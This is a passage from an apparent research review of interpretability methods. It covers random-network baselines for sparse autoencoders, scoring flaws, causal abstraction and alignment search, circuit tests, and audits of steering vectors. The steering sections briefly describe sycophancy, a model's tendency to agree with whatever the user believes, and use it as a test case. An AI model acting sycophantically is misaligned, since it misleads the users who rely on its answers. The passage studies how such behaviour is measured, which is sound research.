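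The soft-frozen decoder also has a lot of freedom. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so each can turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that can turn this far can reach about 0.6 with almost any target. Raising the minimum to 0.95 lowers that to about 0.3. With this stricter minimum, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the extra freedom explains little of the baseline's success on those two tests.

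### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

In the simplest version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions; one of them, BatchTopK, found 3. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

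An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. The artificial features were independent, unlike those of a real network, but TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions remained competitive with the fully trained one.

### Real structure in random networks

In the method's defence, its labels for random networks can be correct. If a feature of a random network is active only on "tasks", then "the word 'tasks'" is a faithful label. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoder features may accurately reflect the simple computation a random network performs. It would still be a mistake to treat the label as evidence of something the model learned, and the same applies to the probes that detect sentiment in random versions of BERT.

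Trained and random models do differ on tasks that depend less on individual words. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. A knight fork depends on how several pieces stand and need not be rare as an unusual word is, so an autoencoder is less likely to find it in a random network. They also cite a 2023 study of one-layer language models in which label scores clearly distinguished trained from random weights. The random baseline thus varies with the task and the model, so researchers have to measure it each time.

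### How much the scoring contributes

Another reply, a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays the view of several interpretability researchers that the random-transformer results are valid but partly due to the labelling pipeline and its scoring.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a serious flaw in some of these pipelines. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels, stores fuzzing tests in which 91% of the active passages have the feature's peak on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Under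 a different assumption about how the software placed them, the rule's score dropped to 88.0%.

The language models probably did not use this shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The shortcut is also unlikely to explain the results on random transformers, because a scorer that relied on the position of the marks should have given the noise control high scores too.

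Chen also cut passages at random points, which removes the position cue, and had a commercial prediction model simulate 49 features from their labels. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about their own features, but the test does not show whether the language model would have those features without training.

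van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far scores depend on arbitrary choices. Fuzzing, the main score in the study of random transformers, was the least reliable. When they only reworded the labels, stable differences between features accounted for about a quarter of the variation in fuzzing scores, compared with over 80% for detection. But detection was also unreliable when they drew a new sample of passages from the same source. The ten best features on one draw then overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would.

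Averages over many features were much steadier, so these results weaken Heap and colleagues' comparison less than they weaken claims based on a few features chosen for their high scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard collection of tests for autoencoders and recommends dropping two of them.

### Similar averages, different features

Defenders also argue that two autoencoders can have the same average score but very different features. The entropy results support this, and so does work on whether features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

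In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

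An average over all features mixes stable and unstable ones, which differed in their effect on the reconstruction and in their labels. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

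A frozen decoder would fail a test of whether the same features recur across training runs. Its directions are random, so two frozen decoders with different random starts would share practically no features. However, stability does not show that the language model learned a feature, because an autoencoder can also find consistent traces of single words in a random transformer. Unstable features are not necessarily noise either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, which each autoencoder divides up differently.

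*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one type of autoencoder came close to the 500-million-token one on reconstruction and several other tests, but only 2% of its features closely matched a feature in the larger-data one. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even moderately matched features could have unrelated labels, such as medical terms in one autoencoder and mathematical expressions or code in the other. The defence is therefore right that averages hide differences between features, but for the same reason a good average is poor evidence for any single feature.

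### Features that miss their own concept

A label such as "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on harmful requests in general. But the label is based only on passages where the feature was active, and the feature may have been inactive on many similar passages.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. However, the researchers had first excluded nearly 80% of the sampled features, mainly ones that were rare or stopped responding when the passages were shortened.

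Raters who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. They rated all the negative controls, which were passages written for other features, as unrelated or only weakly related. The failures to activate were therefore mostly due to the features rather than the passages.

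Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found that better reconstruction can come with less reliable features. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and checked whether features stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Raising k, the number of features each token may use, from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the chance that a rarer feature survived a paraphrase from 65% to 50%. These features often only just made it into the top k, so a small change in wording could push them out. Some may respond to wording rather than meaning, and those should drop out. But when the team trained the autoencoder to keep active features ranked above their close competitors, survival rose by about 9 percentage points with little change in reconstruction, so at least some of the losses were avoidable.

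## Matching an algorithm or a circuit to a network

A labelled feature describes something in a network's activations, but not how the network turns an input into an answer. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network implements a particular algorithm, or that a small part of it (a circuit) performs a task. They test such claims by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected.

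### Swapping values between two inputs

Suppose a network receives three pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the other pairs does. Let a, b and c be true if the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. One algorithm computes a ∧ b ("a and b") and b ∧ c, then answers "yes" if either is true. Another computes a ∨ c ("a or c") and b, then answers "yes" if both are true. The algorithms agree on every input, so the network's answers cannot show which one it uses, if either.

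An interchange intervention looks for an algorithm's intermediate values inside the network. To test whether a group of neurons holds b:

1. Run the network on a base input in which only the first pair matches. The correct answer is "no".
2. Run it on a source input in which the second pair matches, and record the activations of those neurons.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded values.
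4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With a true, c false and b switched to true, b ∧ (a ∨ c) is true, so the network should now answer "yes".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. On a balanced yes-no task, guessing would score about 50%. A high IIA is the usual evidence that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and a probe cannot provide this kind of evidence. In a causal abstraction, changing the algorithm's values has the same effects as making the corresponding changes inside the network.

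### Learning where to make the swap

A network may spread b over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns where to make the swap. If h is the activation at one layer:

1. Multiply h by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates the activation without stretching it, to get z = Wh.
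2. Reserve the first k numbers in z for one of the algorithm's values and the next k for another. Leave the remaining numbers alone.
3. Do this for a base and a source input, and copy the numbers for the chosen value from the source into the base. Call the result z′.
4. Rotate back, h′ = W⁻¹z′, and run the remaining layers.
5. Adjust W to bring the output closer to the algorithm's, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
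6. After training, measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

The researcher has to choose k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it too. Training returns a matrix for any algorithm, but the IIA can be low, so the method can fail.

In the original experiments, the researchers found perfect alignments for two tasks. One was to judge whether items are equal, and the other was to judge whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". In the second task, however, they could split the part of the network that seemed to hold the relation between the words into parts that held the identity of each word, so even a perfect score had not settled what the network stored.

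### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

The matrix W is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
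- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since no two inputs share an activation, an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value, and put it in one coordinate, keeping the rest of the information in the others. After a swap, the reverse map sends the new combination to an activation from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

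Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from a limited number of examples, so they also trained maps, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. The networks they tried to explain included some with random weights, which the theorem does not cover because such networks do not solve the task.

One small network had to decide whether two pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. With linear maps, the algorithm's IIA dropped substantially at the third layer, which would suggest that the network uses these intermediate values earlier. With a nonlinear map, IIA was close to 100% at all three layers, so it no longer indicated where the network uses them. On a version of the network with random weights, the most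 complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

In the language model tests, Pythia models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But with a nonlinear map, the algorithm fitted all four models almost perfectly when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complex map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. A randomization test on these scores would have found no evidence that the trained model implements the algorithm.

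The test sentences in this experiment were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the random model, though it still scored 100% on the trained one. The map for the random model had probably learned how that model encodes particular names, so testing on new names is a useful control even for flexible maps.

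Every kind of map also failed to match the network to one algorithm for the two-pair task. The algorithm's first step copies the first item, and its IIA stayed at around 50%. The nonlinear map reached over 99% on its training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It could memorize a limited number of swaps but was apparently too small to learn the complicated function in the proof.

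### Controls on linear maps

As a positive control, Sutter and colleagues used a task like the one with three pairs. They trained one network to store a ∧ b and b ∧ c in its second layer, and another to store b and a ∨ c. With a linear map at that layer, each algorithm scored about 100% on the network trained to store its values. The other algorithm scored around 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With a nonlinear map, both algorithms scored close to 100% on both networks.

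Linear maps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answers. The control favoured linear maps, though, because training had put each value in its own set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it. Other networks may store information nonlinearly, and a linear map could then miss an algorithm that the network uses. Researchers have no agreed way to decide how flexible a map should be, a problem that Sutter and colleagues trace to earlier arguments about the size of probes.

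*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* describes a replication with linear maps on BERT. The model had to judge whether one sentence implies another. "She has a poodle" implies "She has a dog", but with "not" added to both, the second sentence implies the first. The proposed algorithm stores whether there is a negation and how the two differing words ("poodle" and "dog") are related, then reverses the relation if there is a negation. The best of three runs had an IIA of 95.2%, close to the perfect score in the original study.

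With fully random weights, the IIA was 36% to 39%, depending on how much of the activation the search could swap. The author also randomized the trained model gradually from the top, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for heat maps. Randomizing only the final classifier hardly changed the IIA, but continuing down to layer 9, where the swap took place, lowered it to 55%. In the trained model, the IIA was about 50% with shuffled labels and about the same with made-up intermediate values.

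Alignment search passed all three checks, but the random-weights check may have been easy to pass. The random network's score on the task itself (an F1 of about 0.33) is what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer when the two classes are equally common. If the network's output hardly responded to anything, few swaps could have had the predicted effect. The false algorithms were also obviously wrong, as the author acknowledges, and a plausible rival would have been harder to reject.

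Linear maps can also find some spurious structure in random networks. According to the same replication, the original study's IIA on a random network rose to 64% when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. But on the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

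A linear map can also find a swap that works for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap may change the output as if a feature had changed, but do so by activating a normally dormant pathway.

For example, suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if a feature is present and −1 if it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on all ordinary inputs, though later layers would respond if it changed. The network normally uses the feature through some other part of the activation. Now take a base (−1, 0) and a source (1, 0), and swap their values along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The base becomes

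(−1, 0) + [(1, 0) · d − (−1, 0) · d] d = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so the output can change as if the feature had appeared. Swapping either number alone would have had no effect, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second is 0 in both inputs. Alignment search could still select the diagonal, because its training rewards only the right output.

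Makelov and colleagues looked for the extra evidence that would show a swap to be faithful, rather than concluding that such swaps are useless. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop alignment search, replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their swaps.

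The dispute is partly about what an explanation is for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reply included the practical argument that alignment search still lets people predict and control the model. In the example above, the swap does control the output. But it produces an activation, (0, 1), that never occurs on ordinary inputs, so it is a poor guide to what the network does when nobody intervenes.

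### Comparing circuits with random circuits

Researchers can also start by finding the circuit that performs a task and then interpret it, rather than starting with an algorithm. In a language model, they usually define a circuit as a subset of the connections between attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. A circuit is faithful if it behaves much like the full model on the task.

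To run a circuit alone, the tester has to replace the values that the missing connections would have carried. The replacements can be zeros or values from a similar input that lacks the crucial detail. If the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, the altered input might have 1901 in place of 1973.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

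- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the tester has added to it.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two were positive controls, because researchers had compiled known programs into their networks. The other four came from trained models.

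| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Naming the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss such a departure.

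They also compared each of the four circuits from trained models with 100 random ones, built from random paths between the model's input and output. To pass, a circuit had to be significantly more faithful than 90% of the random circuits. The two circuits that had failed every strict test beat even random circuits 90% of the size of the full model, while the other two beat random circuits 30% of its size.

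These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, but they contain unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections from the later-year circuit, and about 20% from the circuit for naming the recipient, with little loss of faithfulness.

Removing either of these two circuits did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from altered inputs, but not when they were zeros. The amount of damage therefore depends as much on the replacement values as on the circuit.

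A random circuit is a different null model from a random network. It keeps the trained weights, so comparing a circuit with random ones tests whether that part of the model is better than most others. This comparison cannot show that the circuit is the only good one, because a hundred random draws could easily miss another good one.

### Counting explanations in small networks

Méloux and colleagues searched systematically for rival explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

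They then started from algorithms instead. They listed 56 XOR algorithms for a network of this depth and tested two of them. They found 159 ways to match these to the network's neurons with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues count an algorithm as a separate explanation each time it appears in different neurons, so the totals overstate the disagreement. But the two algorithms use different intermediate steps, and since both score perfectly, the researcher has no way to choose between them.

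Wider networks had more explanations. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Selecting the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate.

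Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform far more tasks than these toy networks, so they may have fewer rival explanations for each task, but nobody has shown this. In a somewhat larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

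### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reduces the problem to a network with two internal nodes. The input X is 0 or 1, nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is "A or B", which always equals X. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and fixes the others at 0.

| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
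|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, the first three circuits all match the network perfectly. A preference for small circuits leaves two of them, A only and B only. Simplicity gives no reason to choose between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. The preference also rules out the one circuit that contains both of the network's pathways.

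Two further interventions distinguish the circuits. When X is 0 and the tester sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both nodes fits every result. Both interventions are interchange interventions, because each sets a node to the value it would have if X were 1.

Before those interventions, the network's circuit was non-identifiable, meaning that several incompatible explanations fitted the evidence equally well. A million more ordinary runs would still have left the three circuits tied, and the accurate report would have been that either pathway is enough.

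The two-pathway network is a case of overdetermination, where several mechanisms could each produce the output alone. The remedy is to intervene in more ways. Underspecification is a different problem, where the method allows so many explanations that many of them fit the evidence, whether or not the network has redundant mechanisms. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for example by limiting alignment search to linear maps or limiting the size of a probe. Using the remedy for one problem on the other can do harm, as the preference for small circuits did here.

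Richer evidence can sometimes help with underspecification too. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates one layer of another network, on a layer that computes absolute values. One input made up 5% of the training data, and the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original layer treats it like any other. Matching the layer's outputs did not rule this out. The special feature disappeared when Olah also penalized differences in how the transcoder's and the layer's outputs respond to small changes in the input. He describes the work as very preliminary.

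Large networks often have backup pathways. Researchers have removed components that seemed important and seen no change in behaviour, because other components compensated. The interventions to try were obvious in the two-node network, but some backups in a language model may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers do not know in advance which interventions will reveal them.

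## Steering vectors and the concepts they are named after

Steering is simpler than an interchange intervention. The researcher adds one fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes to push its behaviour towards a named concept, such as honesty, flattery or Paris. If the behaviour changes as hoped, researchers often treat the vector as the model's own representation of that concept. They also use steering to check a verbalizer's descriptions and to insert a concept into a model before asking it about its internal state.

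### From pairs of examples to a vector

The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA). To build a vector against sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes:

1. Write n pairs of texts that share a question. In each pair, the answer in x_i⁺ corrects the user and the answer in x_i⁻ agrees with the user.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activation h at the last token, at one layer.
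3. Subtract within each pair: d_i = h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻).
4. Average the differences to get d̄, and divide by its length to get the steering vector v.
5. While the model generates its reply, replace each activation h at that layer with h + cv. The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the other way.

Subtraction removes what the two texts in a pair share, and averaging reduces differences specific to one pair. But step 4, like the training of a probe, returns a vector for any set of pairs, even if a coin toss decides which text in each pair counts as positive. Dividing that vector by its length then makes it as long as a real steering vector.

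Two vectors with the same name can also behave differently. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) varied which activations the vectors were built from and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Vectors built from the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time, averaged over three models, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over an answer that displays it.

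Researchers also cannot easily tell from the examples whether a vector will work. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked (r = −0.045).

### What a random direction rules out

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after. The usual control is to add random vectors of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes this control for a vector meant to make Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. Random vectors left one score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. The paper concludes that the effect is "intrinsic to the computed direction".

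The control rules out length as the whole explanation, but random vectors are easy to beat, as they were for probes. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any given direction has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for a layer with 5,120 dimensions. Random vectors are therefore almost at right angles to the real vector and to a vector for any other concept. Beating them does not show that the real vector would beat one built for a different concept, or one built from the same texts with arbitrary labels.

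Giving two vectors the same length also doesn't ensure that they affect the model equally. Later layers may barely respond to one and respond strongly to the other, so the second could outperform the first just by disturbing the model more.

### Matching vectors by their effect on unrelated text

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, designed an audit that addresses both problems. They measure the size of a push by how much it changes the model's predictions on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

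κ = the average of KL(normal predictions ‖ steered predictions) over the neutral prompts.

For every vector, real or null, they search for a strength c that puts κ between 0.09 and 0.11. The search uses only the neutral prompts, so no vector gains an advantage from having its strength tuned on the behaviour itself.

The mathematics of small pushes shows what this achieves. The change in predictions is approximately

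κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. The change in a behaviour score s is about c(v · ∇s), where ∇s is the gradient of the score. Solving the first equation for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

When κ is the same for all vectors, they can differ only in the last fraction, which compares how much a direction moves the behaviour with how much it disturbs predictions in general. If the vectors are matched by length instead, the general disturbance can still vary. Matching by κ could give different strengths with a different set of neutral prompts.

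### Three families of null vectors

Luo and colleagues compared the real vector with 320 null vectors from each of three families:

- **Random directions.** Every direction is equally likely.
- **The main activation subspace.** These vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. They test whether any push within the busiest part of the space would work.
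- **Sign-shuffled pairs.** These vectors are (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where a coin toss sets each ε_i to +1 or −1. This is the shuffled-label control, applied within each pair.

The main experiment steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy at layer 28 and tested it on 128 items. The score was the difference between two answers' logits, the raw numbers the model turns into probabilities. The real vector raised this score by 4.23 on average.

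| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Draws above 4.23 | Adjusted p | Spread of cosine with the real vector | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-shuffled pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, after correcting for three comparisons. The real vector passed against the first two families and failed against the shuffled pairs. It failed narrowly, since it would still have passed with two shuffled draws above 4.23. An earlier screen with 100 draws per family could not have produced a pass, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03.

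The full test also had a requirement for the items where steering worked worst. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, so on at least seven items the vector made the model more inclined to give the sycophantic answer. The real vector failed this requirement against all three families. Luo and colleagues have not measured how often the requirement would reject a good vector, so they treat the result as a failure to establish the claim, not as evidence against it.

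Random directions also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. If the score responded linearly, random pushes would cancel out, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Some of the rise therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any way. But most of the real vector's effect depends on its direction, since reversing the vector lowered the score by 3.90.

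### Why shuffled vectors still point along the real one

Averaged over many shuffles, the coin tosses cancel out and none of the concept remains, but a single shuffled vector can still contain much of it. The four shuffled vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities with it of 0.93, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80, so they pointed in much the same direction.

To see why this happens, let u be the direction of the real vector, and let p_i = d_i · u be the component of pair i's difference, d_i, along u.

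1. The part of a shuffled vector that lies along u is (1/n) Σ ε_i p_i. The signs are independent, so this has a mean of zero and a spread of rms(p_i)/√n, where rms is the root mean square.
2. The length of the whole shuffled vector is about rms(‖d_i‖)/√n, because the products of different pairs' signs cancel on average.
3. The cosine is the part along u divided by the length. The two factors of √n cancel, which leaves

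spread of the cosine ≈ A = rms(p_i) / rms(‖d_i‖).

A is high when the pairs all differ in much the same direction as the average difference. For the Qwen3-14B vector it is 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. Luo and colleagues also compared A with the spread in simulated shuffles for 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models. The correlation was 0.979, and the spread was never below 0.44.

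Since n cancels, adding more pairs does not necessarily help, and better pairs make the problem worse. If every pair differed in exactly the same direction, A would be 1 and each shuffled vector would point either along the real one or directly against it. A shuffled average is usually short before rescaling, but the audit rescales every vector to the same κ, so about half of the null vectors would be identical to the real one. Even a perfect steering vector would then fail the audit.

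### What the failed comparison means

The similarity between the shuffled vectors and the real one does not invalidate the p-value of 0.0156. A sign-shuffling test is valid if the two texts in each pair are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no systematic difference if the concept had no effect, and the similarity does not violate that condition. Luo and colleagues therefore kept their original verdict, and noted that they thought of measuring the cosines only after seeing the results.

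The cosines show that the shuffled vectors still contain some of the concept, so the real vector's failure to clearly outperform them is poor evidence that it is unrelated to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing A and the cosines next to any such p-value. Computing them takes a line of linear algebra and no further runs of the model.

Exchangeability is also hard to check for these pairs. The positive answers all began with "No" and the negative ones with "Yes". Shuffling breaks the vector's link to both the concept and the opening word, so even a clear pass would not have shown whether the vector represented correcting false beliefs or saying "No".

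Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A vector for factual correction should improve responses to the first prompt without making responses to the second worse. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. In all four cases, the vector raised the score on prompts where the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score on prompts where the user was right. The vector therefore looks more like one for contradicting the user than one for correcting facts.

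The results for free-form answers differed from the scores. Human raters found that when the user was wrong, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often, with no clear harm when the user was right. Qwen3-14B, the only model with a good result on the scores, gained less than 2 points.

### Whether a good vector can pass

Luo and colleagues also ran positive controls. They built vectors to make each model continue English text in French, an easy change to recognize. These vectors passed the full test in both models, including the part about the worst items. Vectors against toxic language, which the researchers expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3-14B. However, none of these three passes held under a conservative check that allowed for a slight departure from exchangeability.

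They also made artificial vectors with a known cosine to the gradient of the sycophancy score. For these they used a simpler rule, which counted a cosine as detected if most of the vectors at that cosine beat the 95th percentile of all three null families. The test detected a cosine of 0.20 but missed 0.15. The real vector's cosine was 0.154, so the comparison of averages could easily miss a vector as closely aligned with the gradient as the real one.

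The sycophancy audit covers one behaviour, one layer and one way of building vectors. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied similar controls to CAA vectors for seven behaviours in four models, at 109 combinations of behaviour, layer and strength. The CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The average effect was close to zero for each of the three controls, which were random vectors matched for length, random vectors matched for KL divergence, and sign-shuffled vectors.

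On average, the shuffled vectors have about as little effect as the random ones, but this can hide large effects in opposite directions that cancel out, because a shuffled vector is about as likely to point against the real vector as along it. The upper end of the distribution therefore matters more than the average. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length random vectors in 105 of the 109 cases, that of the KL-matched vectors in 92, and that of the shuffled vectors in 79. For Llama 3.1, it beat the shuffled vectors in only 53% of cases. Raj treats these counts as descriptive because each case had only 20 null vectors per family.

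### Vectors built for something else

A rival concept is a stricter control than a random direction, because its vector also comes from real differences between texts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, applied this control to 17 models. For example, the Paris concept passed only if its vector raised the probability of words for Paris relative to words for Tokyo, a Tokyo vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, between 71% and 100% of 24 concepts passed.

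They also found a false result caused by the size of the push. With a fixed strength c, steering seemed to work better in larger models, but the same c moved the activations by 12% to 27% of their length, depending on the model. The trend was no longer significant once they scaled the push to the length of each model's activations and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts.

Researchers build a function vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested two of these vectors, one for translating English into Spanish in Llama and one for changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen. The test prompts contained scrambled demonstrations, such as "dog → gato" and "cat → perro", and the vector had to restore the right answer.

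The score compares steering with a stronger intervention, which copies the final token's activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means steering helped as much as copying. The researchers also tested four comparison vectors of the same length: the difference between the correct and scrambled prompts for that question, the average of this difference over other questions, a function vector for another task, and a random vector.

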